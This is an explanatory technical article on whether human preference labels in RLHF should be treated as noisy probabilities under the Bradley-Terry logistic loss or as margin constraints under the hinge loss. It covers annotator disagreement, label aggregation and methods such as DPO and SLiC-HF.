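# Human preference labels as noisy probabilities or as hard constraints in model training

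## Preference labels and the two ways of training on them

Preference training is the stage at which developers adjust a language model to human judgements of its answers. Usually, a person compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the family of methods developed around such comparisons. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) explains that these methods are appealing because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and they find that far easier than writing a good one themselves.

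People often disagree about which response is better, though, and training methods handle this disagreement differently. One approach treats each recorded choice as a random draw from a probability, so a dissenting vote is evidence about how strong the preference is. Another treats the choice as a requirement that the preferred response score higher. A third models the people who disagree.

### From a comparison to a trained model

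A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses A and B, and at least one person's judgement of which is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected about 40,000 such pairs. The team took prompts from real chatbot conversations, had two different models respond to each, and gave every pair to three to five annotators. Each annotator rated the pair on a six-step scale, which ran from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other with no option for a tie, and explained the choice in one or two sentences. For each pair, the team kept the three judgements that agreed most closely. They dropped pairs where those three differed by more than two points, then averaged and rounded the scores for the rest. Pairs with a rounded score of zero stayed in the public dataset but were not used for training.

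Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce each annotator's answer to one "chosen" and one "rejected" response, whatever scale the annotator used. The chosen response may still be wrong, because the annotator may have picked the less bad of two wrong responses.

Developers then use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives each response to a prompt a single number, its score. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into that number. Training depends only on the score gap, z, which is the score of A minus the score of B, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing.

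In the reinforcement learning step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty with weight β keeps the language model close to the version it started from, called the reference model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the known solution, in which the ideal trained model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(score/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. This multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by exp(z/β), where z is A's score minus B's, so the size of the gap matters as well as its sign.

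Direct preference optimization (DPO) runs that formula backwards. If the trained model's probabilities come from the scores, then the scores can come from the probabilities: the score of a response is β times the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, plus a constant. The constant is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels in the gap:

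z = β log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B)/π_ref(B)]

Here π is the model being trained and π_ref is the reference model. Developers put this z directly into the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and need no separate reward model. The points below about z apply to both ways of training.

### Ten annotators and two losses

Suppose ten annotators compare A and B, and seven prefer A. If only these ten people's views count, the preference share p, the fraction who prefer A, is 0.7.

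The probabilistic treatment requires the gap between the two responses' scores to predict this split. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that A wins a comparison with probability 1/(1+exp(−z)), where z is the gap. A gap of 0 gives A an even chance of winning, and a gap of about 0.85 gives it a 70% chance. A gap of 3 would wrongly predict that 95% of votes go to A, even though the scores rank the responses correctly.

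The constraint treatment requires only that A score higher than B, usually by at least some margin, say 1. A gap of 3 is then exactly as good as a gap of 1. If a developer treats each of the ten votes as a constraint, no pair of scores can satisfy them all, because seven require A to score higher and three require B to. The developer has to declare A the winner by majority first, or else turn the requirement into a penalty that grows with the size of the violation.

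The standard loss for labels treated as noisy probabilities is the logistic loss, which is log(1+exp(−z)) for a vote in favour of A. Minimising it fits the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood. For hard constraints, the standard is the hinge loss, max(0, 1−z), which penalises z for falling below a margin of 1. For a vote in favour of B, both losses use −z in place of z.

| Score gap z | Logistic loss | Hinge loss |
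|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 |

On the left, where the model has the order badly wrong, both losses rise by about one point for each extra point of error. The curves differ on the right. The hinge loss falls in a straight line until the gap reaches the margin and is zero from there on, so a pair that already meets the margin has no further influence on training. The logistic loss flattens gradually but never reaches zero. Its slope is 0.5 at a gap of 0 and still about 0.05 at a gap of 3, so every vote for A keeps pushing the gap wider, though more weakly as the gap grows. Given all ten votes, the logistic loss is smallest at the gap that predicts 70%, while the hinge loss is smallest at the margin on the majority's side.

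Developers have used both methods on language models. Raheja and Pochhi write the two losses as functions of the same z. The logistic loss gives DPO, and the hinge loss gives SLiC-HF. Some methods combine the two. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the gap before applying the logistic loss. In Lambert's example, the margin is 3 when one response is rated 5 and the other 2. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains from it. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) objects more fundamentally that such margins are not based on a model of how people report the strength of a preference, and that someone has to choose their values by hand.

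The probabilistic treatment is much older. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each item evokes an impression that fluctuates between occasions, so the weaker item sometimes wins. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published what is now called the Bradley-Terry formula in 1929 to rate chess players from an incomplete tournament. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it again in 1952 for experiments in which judges compare items two at a time. Thurstone's basic case was one observer judging the same pair repeatedly. He extended it to many observers judging once each, which is the situation that preference datasets mostly record.

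Margins come from the support vector machine, a 1990s classifier that finds the boundary with the widest empty strip between two classes. Around 2000, Ralf Herbrich and colleagues, and then Thorsten Joachims, applied the idea to ranking. Joachims treated a click on a search result as a sign that it should rank above results the user had passed over. His method allowed violations of these constraints but penalized them, and margin methods have generally treated "hard" constraints this way in practice.

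### Four ways to get seven votes out of ten

Neither loss depends on why three people voted for B. There are at least four possible reasons.

They may have slipped: misread the instructions, skimmed a response, or clicked the wrong button. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a likely case in PRISM, a dataset in which people rate responses on a 100-point scale. A chatbot had merely repeated the user's prompt, and the same annotator gave this failure 1 on one occasion and 47 on another. (Their evidence consists of ratings, not choices between two responses, but the lapse is easy to imagine in either.)

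The annotators may instead be nearly indifferent and have answered only because the form required it. One person in PRISM rated the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100, and those scores probably don't reflect a real opinion. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that a tie is still informative, since several people who all choose "tie" agree with one another.

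One person's judgement of a response can also vary from day to day when there are real considerations to weigh. Ghafouri and colleagues cite an annotator who gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 and later 54. A reader could see the answer as balanced or evasive, and may see it differently on different days.

Finally, the three may apply different standards or hold different values. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a user asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response has 356 words and the other has 53, and annotators split according to how much detail they like. In another of their pairs, one response rejects all physical discipline of pets and the other lists acceptable forms of it. Not every such split reflects different values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful"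 may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, in which case the two are answering different questions. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous instructions from subjectivity, where the answer depends on the annotator's own values.

Four different situations can produce a 7 to 3 split among ten people comparing answers A and B. If all ten prefer A but each picks B by mistake one time in ten, about 6% of panels will split 7 to 3, which is more than 2,000 pairs in a dataset of 40,000. If all ten are indifferent and choose at random, 7 to 3 for A happens about 12% of the time. If each person would choose A on seven days out of ten, 7 to 3 is the most likely result, with a probability of about 27%. If seven people want a short answer and three want a long one, the split is certain.

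Asking the same ten people again would help to tell these explanations apart. If the three dissenting votes were slips, nearly everyone would now choose A. If the annotators were indifferent, they would again choose at random. If their judgement varies, they would probably split near 7 to 3 again, but with different people in the minority. If they apply different standards, the same three would dissent. Repetition would not reveal whether those three hold other values or only understand the instructions differently, because they would be consistent either way. The test is also seldom possible. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely judges the same output twice.

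How often each reason applies is an empirical question, and it matters because the reasons call for different remedies. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into noise, which obscures a true label and can be removed with better procedures, and signal, which comes from people's beliefs and experience and should be kept. Slips and conflicts of values fit this scheme well, but the two cases in between fit it badly. On Ghafouri and colleagues' account, a person who would choose A three times out of four has a weak preference that a developer can defensibly train on, and a single true label would misdescribe it.

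### Where the three votes can disappear

Disagreement between annotators can disappear from the data as early as collection, before anyone chooses a loss function. According to Xu and colleagues, major public preference datasets either have one annotator per pair or publish a single consensus label. With one annotator, the example pair is recorded as "A preferred" with probability 0.7 and as "B preferred" with probability 0.3, and either record looks the same as one from a unanimous pair. As Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) stress in *ResponseRank*, such a record gives the direction of a preference but not its strength. Some information about strength remains in the dataset as a whole, because a thousand similar pairs with one vote each will still contain roughly 300 votes for the less popular kind of response, but the reward model has to infer that strength by generalising across pairs.

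Reducing several votes to a majority label leaves the developer with less information about disagreement than collecting one vote per pair. If ten people vote 7 to 3 for A on each of the same thousand pairs and the developer keeps only the winners, all thousand labels favour A, and a model can't recover the minority preference by generalising across them. A majority label does protect against annotators' slips, which is a good reason to want one. Filtering can also remove disagreement. Under the HelpSteer3 procedure, if five annotators split three to two and the three agree on how much better their favourite is, the two dissenters count as outliers and the pair goes into the data as unanimous. Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and credit it in part to this filtering.

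The alternative is to keep the votes, either individually or as a soft label, which is the recorded fraction of votes for A. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does this when a dataset has several votes per pair. The logistic loss can use a soft label directly. If the label is 0.7, the loss is 0.7 times the loss for a vote for A plus 0.3 times the loss for a vote for B.

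The training loss can discard information that the preference labels still contain. A score gap of 1 minimises the hinge loss both for a pair that split ten people 7 to 3 and for a pair on which all ten agreed. The logistic loss distinguishes the two pairs, but it retains only the proportion of votes. Three dissenting votes lead to the same score gap whether they were slips or firm convictions, because one number per response can't record who voted which way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, acknowledges this limit and says that the Bradley-Terry model is used because it yields a simple loss, not because human values really are single numbers.

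## The case for treating labels as noisy probabilities

The probabilistic treatment assumes that people's choices are partly random and that people reverse themselves more often when two options are close in value. The rate of reversals therefore measures how close the options are. A reward model should learn that rate as well as which option wins, because later stages of training use the size of the score gap. With a further assumption about how the randomness is distributed, these premises lead to the Bradley-Terry model and the logistic loss.

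### What reversals measure

People often answer differently when experimenters give them the same choice twice. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, people made a series of choices that brought them close to indifference, then faced one of the last choices again. They repeated their earlier answer 70.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. If everyone had the same fixed chance of picking the option they favoured, this repeat rate would imply a chance of about 82%. In a similar experiment, *Ambiguity preferences for health*, subjects repeated their answers 76% of the time.

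Some apparent randomness in people's choices could come from a stable habit the experimenter hasn't noticed. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* tested this by having people play identical games twice. A stable habit would produce the same choice both times, but players were often inconsistent, so at least part of the noise was random. These players weren't comparing chatbot responses, but one PRISM annotator gave the same routine greeting three very different ratings, which suggests that judgements of chatbot responses are no steadier.

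The second premise has broad support in psychology and economics. According to *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty*, people choose more consistently the more strongly they prefer one option, across a wide variety of tasks, and they usually take longer when the choice is close. The usual explanation is a random-utility model, such as the one in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*. In this model, a random term is added to each option's value when the person chooses, and the person picks the option with the larger total. Small random terms can therefore reverse a choice only when the two values are close. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, contrast this with a simpler kind of noise from learning theory, in which every label has the same chance of being wrong. We could then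 learn nothing about the options from the error rate.

A reward model should learn how often people prefer one response to another, not just which one they usually prefer. Reinforcement learning raises an average score, which depends on how far apart the responses are, and a ranking doesn't contain that information. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C. The Bradley-Terry model can then score A, B and C at 0.85, 0 and −2.20. A language model that writes A half the time and C half the time averages about −0.67, so it would score higher by always writing B. If the two percentages are swapped, the ranking is still A, B, C, but the same mixture averages about +0.67 and scores higher than B.

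*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for tasks such as driving, where people compare short stretches of behaviour. If people always chose the stretch with the higher total reward, even an infinite set of comparisons might not be enough to recover a reward function that leads to the right behaviour, but noise in their choices provides the missing information.

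### From noise to the Bradley-Terry formula

One model of labeling gives each response a fixed score and, in every comparison, adds an independent random disturbance to each score. The annotator picks the response with the larger total. The disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use to model the largest of many random values. The chance that a disturbance falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

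Write z for A's score minus B's, and suppose A's disturbance is x. Then A wins if B's disturbance is below z + x, which happens with probability exp(−exp(−z−x)). If t stands for exp(−x), this probability is exp(−t·exp(−z)). When x is Gumbel, t has the density exp(−t) on the positive numbers, so averaging over every value of A's disturbance gives

P(A wins) = ∫ exp(−t·exp(−z)) · exp(−t) dt = ∫ exp(−t(1+exp(−z))) dt = 1/(1+exp(−z)),

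with both integrals running from zero to infinity. The result is the Bradley-Terry formula.

The disturbance can have more than one source. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, attribute it to the choice of annotator. In their model, each response has one true value, each annotator has a personal bias about it, and a given annotator would always answer the same way. The label is random only because of which annotator the developer happened to ask. Sun and colleagues add that the same formula follows if the randomness arises within each comparison. The formula is therefore the same whether one person answers inconsistently or different people disagree, and the most serious objection below arises from this.

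The choice of a Gumbel curve matters less. Replacing it with a Gaussian gives Thurstone's model, in which a 90% preference corresponds to a gap 2.4 times as wide as a 70% preference, compared with 2.6 times in the Bradley-Terry model. The models differ more for near-unanimous pairs. A 99% preference corresponds to a gap 4.4 times as wide as a 70% preference in Thurstone's model and 5.4 times as wide in Bradley-Terry. Sun and colleagues say Bradley-Terry is popular because it fits better and its mathematics is easier.

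### The loss that recovers the preference share

Maximum likelihood chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. A vote for A has probability 1/(1+exp(−z)) and a vote for B has probability 1/(1+exp(z)). The probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum to minimise, in which each vote for A contributes log(1+exp(−z)), the logistic loss.

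Lambert warns that maximising the average probability of the votes is a different objective from maximising the average log-probability. In the example of ten annotators, with seven votes for A and three for B, the average probability that the model gives to a vote is 0.3 + 0.4/(1+exp(−z)). This keeps rising as the gap z widens, so a developer who left out the logarithm would train the model to be certain of A.

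With the logarithm, the average loss at preference share p is

L(z) = p·log(1+exp(−z)) + (1−p)·log(1+exp(z)).

Its slope is 1/(1+exp(−z)) − p, the model's predicted share minus the real one. Training widens the gap while the prediction is too low and narrows it while the prediction is too high. The slope is zero only where the two are equal, which is at

z = log(p/(1−p)).

The slope also increases everywhere, so this is the only minimum. The quantity log(p/(1−p)) is the log-odds of the preference. A 7 to 3 split gives log(7/3), or 0.85, and a 9 to 1 split gives log 9, or 2.20. A unanimous vote gives no finite gap. For the 7 to 3 split, the average loss is 0.61 at the best gap, 0.69 at a gap of zero, and 0.95 at a gap of 3. A model that ranks the pair correctly but with far too large a gap therefore has a higher loss than a model that scores both equally.

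Statisticians call a loss on predicted probabilities proper if, whatever the true probability of an event, the average loss is smallest when the prediction equals it (Reid and Williamson, 2009, *Composite Binary Losses*). The loss is strictly proper if no other prediction does as well. A reward model produces scores, not probabilities, so applying the definition requires a function, called a link, to convert between them. With the logistic curve as the link, the logistic loss is strictly proper (*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, 2022). Squared error on the predicted probability is also proper, so properness alone doesn't single out the logistic loss.

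Reid and Williamson conclude that the hinge loss is suited to picking a winner but not to estimating a probability. They take a family of smooth losses that approach the hinge loss and work out which probability each score would imply. As the losses get closer to the hinge, scores short of the margin imply probabilities barely above or below one half.

Properness describes the best possible fit, but a real reward model has to reach that fit with very little data on each response. Sun and colleagues contrast preference datasets with a public leaderboard that ranks 130 chatbots from 1.7 million votes, where each chatbot takes part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. A response in a preference dataset typically takes part in only one, so the reward model has to generalise from similar pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently regular scores, a neural network's estimated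 gaps approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. The estimates are worst for lopsided pairs because, under the formula for z, a small error in the share changes the gap more when the share is extreme. Misjudging a share of 70% as 72% moves the gap by 0.10, while misjudging 97% as 99% moves it by 1.12. How well calibrated trained reward models are in practice has to be measured.

### Separate votes, soft labels and majority labels

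A developer with ten votes on a pair can train on each vote separately or on a single soft label of 0.7. The results are the same. Seven votes for A and three for B add up to a loss of

7·log(1+exp(−z)) + 3·log(1+exp(z)),

which is ten times the loss for the soft label. Multiplying a curve by ten doesn't move its lowest point. The factor does affect how much the pair counts against others in the dataset, since a pair with ten separate votes pulls ten times as hard as a pair with one. A developer who wants exact equivalence can give each soft label a weight equal to its number of votes.

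Keeping only the majority label discards the split between annotators before training starts, and no choice of loss can recover it. Majority labels from small panels also make the scores exaggerate every preference, by an amount that depends on the number of annotators per panel. Suppose the population splits 70 to 30 and the developer asks three random people about each of many similar pairs, keeping the majority. About 78% of panels will favour A, so the logistic loss will settle on a score gap of 1.29 instead of 0.85. With panels of five, the figure is 84% and the gap grows to 1.64. The loss correctly recovers the probability that a panel favours A, which is higher than the probability that a random person does.

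### An allowance for random answers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on learning from comparisons, made the noise more explicit than the formula requires. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, typically answering in three to five seconds. They could also call the clips equally good, which the team recorded as a soft label of 0.5, or impossible to compare, in which case the team dropped the pair.

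Christiano and colleagues then assumed that a person answers completely at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers go to each side, so the predicted chance of a vote for A becomes

0.05 + 0.9/(1+exp(−z)),

which always lies between 5% and 95%. Their reason was that people make some mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the right answer. The plain Bradley-Terry model has no room for this, because it predicts that errors vanish as the gap grows. A vote against a gap of 10 costs about 10 points of ordinary logistic loss, so a single misclick can have a large effect on the scores. With the allowance, it costs at most 3.

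The correction is small for ordinary splits, moving the best gap from 0.85 to 0.96 for a 7 to 3 vote and from 2.20 to 2.83 for a 9 to 1 vote. The standard loss in Lambert's textbook doesn't include it, so a developer who uses that loss treats careless labeling and close calls between responses as the same thing.

### Noise that varies from prompt to prompt

The derivation also assumes that the disturbances have the same spread in every comparison. This is implausible, because judging two long mathematical proofs is surely noisier than judging two answers about a capital city. If A is better than B by 2.20 in both cases, 90% of people choose A with standard noise, and 75% do with noise twice as large. In the noisier case, a Bradley-Terry fit gives a gap of 1.10, half the true difference.

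One reply is that scores have no natural unit, so the spread of the noise can serve as one. This works when the spread is constant because, as Sun and colleagues point out, it is then absorbed into the scores. If the spread varies between prompts, the scores shrink on the prompts that people find hard to judge, and reinforcement learning then changes the language model less on those prompts. A developer might welcome that, since the labels there are less reliable, but it happens without anyone choosing it. A model with a separate variance for each comparison could distinguish the noise from the scores.

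Knox and colleagues raise a different objection, about what people judge when they compare two stretches of behaviour. If one car is speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't yet hit, and another scrapes a wall while escaping a crash, a model based on total reward predicts that people will prefer the first, because it has lost no reward so far. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second. They keep the logistic formula but replace total reward with a measure of how far each stretch departs from the best decisions, and this version predicts people's choices better in a simple grid-based game. The objection matters little for single chatbot answers, though. The two versions are equivalent when both stretches start from the same point, finish the task and involve no luck, which fairly describes two complete responses to one prompt.

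### Indifference and division

A more damaging objection is that an even split can reflect either indifference or strong disagreement, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the two responses equal scores in both cases. Equal scores are sensible if annotators split 5 to 5 over two nearly identical greetings, since nobody minds which one the chatbot uses. But annotators might also split 5 to 5 over whether a response should reject all physical discipline of pets, with each side finding the other's choice unacceptable. Reinforcement learning would then treat the two responses as interchangeable, and about half the users who ask would get an answer they object to.

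The problem is clear in Sun and colleagues' version of the derivation, which assumes that each response has one true value and that annotators are biased around it. It therefore treats an annotator with firmly opposed values as one with a large bias.

Defenders can answer that the model is meant only to predict how the next randomly chosen annotator will vote, and 50% is the right prediction in both cases. They can also say that the problem comes as much from the data as from the formula. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof by Qin and colleagues that the different types of annotator in a population can't be identified from comparisons between two responses, and that rankings of three or more are needed.

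For example, suppose everybody in one group is indifferent between A, B and C and ranks them at random. In a second group, half the people rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair splits 50 to 50 in both groups, so no method that uses only anonymous pairwise votes could distinguish the groups, whether it uses a hinge loss or a logistic one. Full rankings would distinguish them, because nobody in the second group puts B first.

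The reply works as a defence of the formula's predictions, but it doesn't justify using them as a measure of value, as developers do when they train a language model to raise the score. Whether a pooled score is fair to a divided population is a question for social choice theory, and the fitted scores are related to an old voting rule studied in that field, the Borda count.

### Preferences that no score fits

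People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi explain that this can happen when a different attribute decides each comparison, such as accuracy in one and tone in another. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. If each of these preferences gets 70% of the labels, the logistic loss is lowest when all three responses have the same score, which predicts 50% for every comparison.

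Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that the score gaps from A to B, B to C, and C back to A must add up to zero. This rules out cycles, which are the extreme case, but also many preferences that have a consistent order. If 70% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the gaps add up to 1.69, and the model has to predict that 84% prefer A to C. If the real figure is also 70% and each pair has the same number of votes, the best fit gets the order right but all three percentages wrong, predicting 64% for the first two comparisons and 76% for the third.

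Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model by taking random triples of responses, adding up the log-odds around each triangle and averaging the squares of these sums. The result is zero exactly when the model holds. They show that a larger network can remove the error that comes from a network too simple to represent the right scores, but not the error measured by the triangles. DPO has the same problem because it also works with differences between scores.

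How much this favours the constraint treatment depends on the case. Hard constraints can't satisfy a cycle either, but in the consistent example, any scores that rank A above B above C satisfy every majority constraint, so a developer who wants only the order has no misfit to worry about. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, a modest view that seems about right.

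### Whether the order is enough

Sun and colleagues extend that last point to argue that the Bradley-Terry model is unnecessary. If a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, any scores in the right order will pick the same response. The developer can then drop the assumption about Gumbel noise and assume only that annotators are right at least half the time, and more often when the true gap is larger. Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier to predict, from a response alone, whether it won its comparison, and using the classifier's output as the score. They compared this with Bradley-Terry training in more than 12,000 runs on six language models and report that it is an effective alternative.

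Their formal guarantee is weaker than the idea behind it because it applies only if the trained model agrees with more than 85% of the recorded labels. In one of their examples, where both responses come from the same language model, annotators identify the better one about 67% of the time, so no model could agree with such labels more often than that. Wills and colleagues give the idea a firmer basis with a standard result. With unlimited data and no restriction on the predictor's form, a predictor that agrees with the labels as often as possible will also pick the majority's choice on every pair that isn't evenly split.

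So developers can learn the order of responses without the Bradley-Terry model, and the order is enough to pick the best of several responses. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gap between scores. With β set to 1, a gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by 2.3, and a gap of 3 multiplies them by 20. Both gaps put A first, but they produce very different language models. The case for learning probabilities is therefore much stronger for developers who train against the score than for those who use it only to choose among finished responses.

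## The case for treating labels as constraints with a margin

A developer who only needs the right order can drop the theory of random choice and read each label as an inequality requiring the preferred response to score higher. Under a strict reading, each label rules out every reward model that scores the pair the other way. A single mistaken or dissenting label can make this strict version fail, so practical methods allow violations but penalize them. The choice of penalty determines whether the scores reflect how annotators split on a pair.

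### Labels as cuts

Elimination is easiest to see when the score is a weighted sum. Suppose a response's score is w₁ times its accuracy plus w₂ times its brevity, where the developer has to learn w₁ and w₂. Response A has accuracy 3 and brevity 1, and B has accuracy 1 and brevity 2. The score gap is z = 2w₁ − w₂, so a vote for A requires 2w₁ − w₂ > 0. Each choice of weights is a point in a plane, and this inequality keeps only the points on one side of a line through the origin. With more than two features, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the remaining region is called a half-space.

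A second label narrows the range of possible weights further. Suppose someone prefers C to D, where C is less accurate by 1 and briefer by 2. This requires 2w₂ − w₁ > 0. The weights that satisfy both labels are positive, and each is less than twice the other. They form a wedge of 37 degrees, about a tenth of the full circle.

*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) uses this picture to study how people teach robots, and measures each cut in bits. A label that halves the remaining region is worth one bit, and a label that removes three quarters of it is worth two. In the example, the vote for A is worth one bit and the vote for C about 2.3. An algorithm that picks its own questions can't gain more than one bit per answer on average, because it doesn't know the answer in advance. A teacher who knows the right weights can gain more by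 choosing pairs whose labels remove more than half of the region.

If a second annotator compares A and B and prefers B, that vote requires w₂ − 2w₁ > 0. No weights can satisfy this together with the first vote, so the region is empty. (If the rule permits ties, as Mirenzi and Admoni's does, the only weights left are those that give A and B the same score.) When ten annotators split 7 to 3, strict learning fails at the first dissenting vote, and collecting more labels doesn't help, because a new constraint never restores weights that an old one removed. Replacing the ten votes with a majority label removes this contradiction, but majority labels on different pairs can still conflict, for example if another pair has the same difference in accuracy and brevity but the opposite winner.

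So far only the sign of the gap has mattered. Adding a margin changes the requirement to 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1. This has an effect only when something limits the size of the weights, because otherwise any weights that get the order right can be scaled up until they meet the margin. Support vector machines therefore use the smallest weights that give every pair a gap of at least 1. A pair's distance from the dividing line is its gap divided by the length of the weight vector, so the smallest weights leave the widest empty strip around the line. A new pair that differs slightly from a training pair is then less likely to fall on the wrong side.

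### Slack and the hinge loss

Slack variables make contradictory labels tolerable. Each label i gets its own allowance ξᵢ, which can't be negative, and the constraint becomes

zᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ.

The developer then minimises

½‖w‖² + C·Σ ξᵢ,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and C is the price of slack. A very high price brings back the strict version.

For any given weights, the cheapest allowance is easy to find. If the gap is already 1 or more, no slack is needed. Otherwise the slack has to cover the shortfall, 1 − z. In both cases ξ = max(0, 1 − z), which is the hinge loss, and substituting it gives

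½‖w‖² + C·Σ max(0, 1 − zᵢ).

This is the ranking support vector machine of Herbrich and Joachims. It can still find a solution when votes contradict each other. One vote for A and one for B add a total penalty of 2 whenever the score gap between A and B is between −1 and 1, so the votes cancel out and other pairs determine the gap.

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, apply the hinge loss to a language model directly, without a separate reward model. When people prefer A, the loss is

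max(0, δ − log P(A) + log P(B)),

where P is the model's probability of writing each response and δ is the margin. With δ set to 1, the loss is zero once the model is at least 2.7 times as likely to write A as B. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains, developers can use one margin throughout or vary it by prompt, and they add an ordinary fine-tuning loss to keep the model from drifting. On a standard summarisation task, Zhao and colleagues found that the method clearly improved on fine-tuning alone and was competitive with an earlier reinforcement learning system, while being simpler and cheaper to run. It also worked with human feedback that had been gathered on a different model's outputs.

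Other researchers write the same loss with DPO's version of z, which compares the trained model with the reference model and multiplies the result by β. The effect of a given margin then depends heavily on β. When β is 0.1, a margin of 1 requires training to multiply the odds of writing A instead of B by about 22,000.

### The same gap for 7 to 3 and 9 to 1

If a share p of annotators prefers A, the average hinge loss is

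H(z) = p·max(0, 1 − z) + (1 − p)·max(0, 1 + z).

Between −1 and 1, the average loss equals 1 + (1 − 2p)z, where z is A's score minus B's and p is the share of votes for A. This falls as z rises whenever p is above one half. Beyond 1, votes for A add no loss and votes for B add more as z grows, so the average rises. The loss is therefore lowest at a gap of exactly 1, whether the split is 7 to 3, 9 to 1 or 51 to 49. The average loss at that gap is 0.6 for a 7 to 3 split and 0.2 for 9 to 1.

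This happens because the penalty on slack is linear, so seven votes outweigh three at every gap smaller than the margin. If the developer penalizes the square of the slack instead, the best gap becomes 2p − 1, and the scores again reflect how the votes split.

| Share preferring A | Best gap, hinge loss | Best gap, squared hinge loss | Best gap, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | anything from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
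| 51% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| 100% | 1 or more | 1 or more | no finite gap |

The calculation assumes that the model can reach the margin, but a penalty on large weights can prevent that. For example, if the model has a single weight equal to the gap and the slack coefficient is 0.1, ten votes split 7 to 3 give a gap of 0.4, and a 9 to 1 split gives 0.8. A heavily regularized model can therefore retain some information about how the votes split even under the hinge loss, though the gap also depends on the slack coefficient and the number of votes.

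Reinforcement learning passes this loss of information on to the language model. With β at 1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the model's odds of writing A instead of B by 2.7, whether A won 51% or 99% of the votes. Under the logistic loss, the multiplier grows with the majority.

### Reasons to want only the order

The identical gaps are harmless to a developer who wants only the right ordering. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats preference training as ordinary classification, in which the model predicts which of two responses won. This approach makes no assumption about where the preference probabilities come from, so the Bradley-Terry model is one option among many. Replacing DPO's loss with a squared loss gives IPO, and another choice of loss gives SLiC. None of these methods needs a theory of human choice, but the developer has to believe that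 the response most people preferred is the right answer.

The hinge loss also concentrates training on the pairs that the model still gets wrong, because pairs that meet the margin no longer contribute to the gradient. Under the logistic loss, twenty pairs with a gap of 3 together contribute about as much as one pair that the model ranks badly wrong. A large dataset contains many such easy pairs, and widening their gaps further does not improve the ordering.

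A margin matters most when every label looks certain. In a dataset with one vote per pair, a flexible model can fit each pair as if the vote were unanimous. Tang and colleagues note that when a model can separate all the winners from the losers, logistic training keeps pushing the gaps between their scores towards infinity. In DPO, this can make the trained model practically certain to write one response, and the penalty no longer keeps it near the reference model. The hinge loss avoids this because it is zero beyond the margin, so training stops widening the gap.

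However, the argument is about the scale of the gaps, which a developer can also limit by stopping training early or by recording several votes per pair. Several votes help because a pair with even one dissenting vote has a finite best gap under the logistic loss.

### Cutting in batches

A method can count how many labels each reward model violates instead of penalizing the size of each violation. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this for robot control in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*. They first prove that under strict cutting, a single false label permanently removes the true reward model, as the two-vote example suggests. They then collect labels in batches, usually of ten, and keep every reward model that agrees with enough of each batch. With a tolerance of 20%, a model must match at least eight of the ten labels. If no batch contains more than two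 false labels, the true reward model is always kept.

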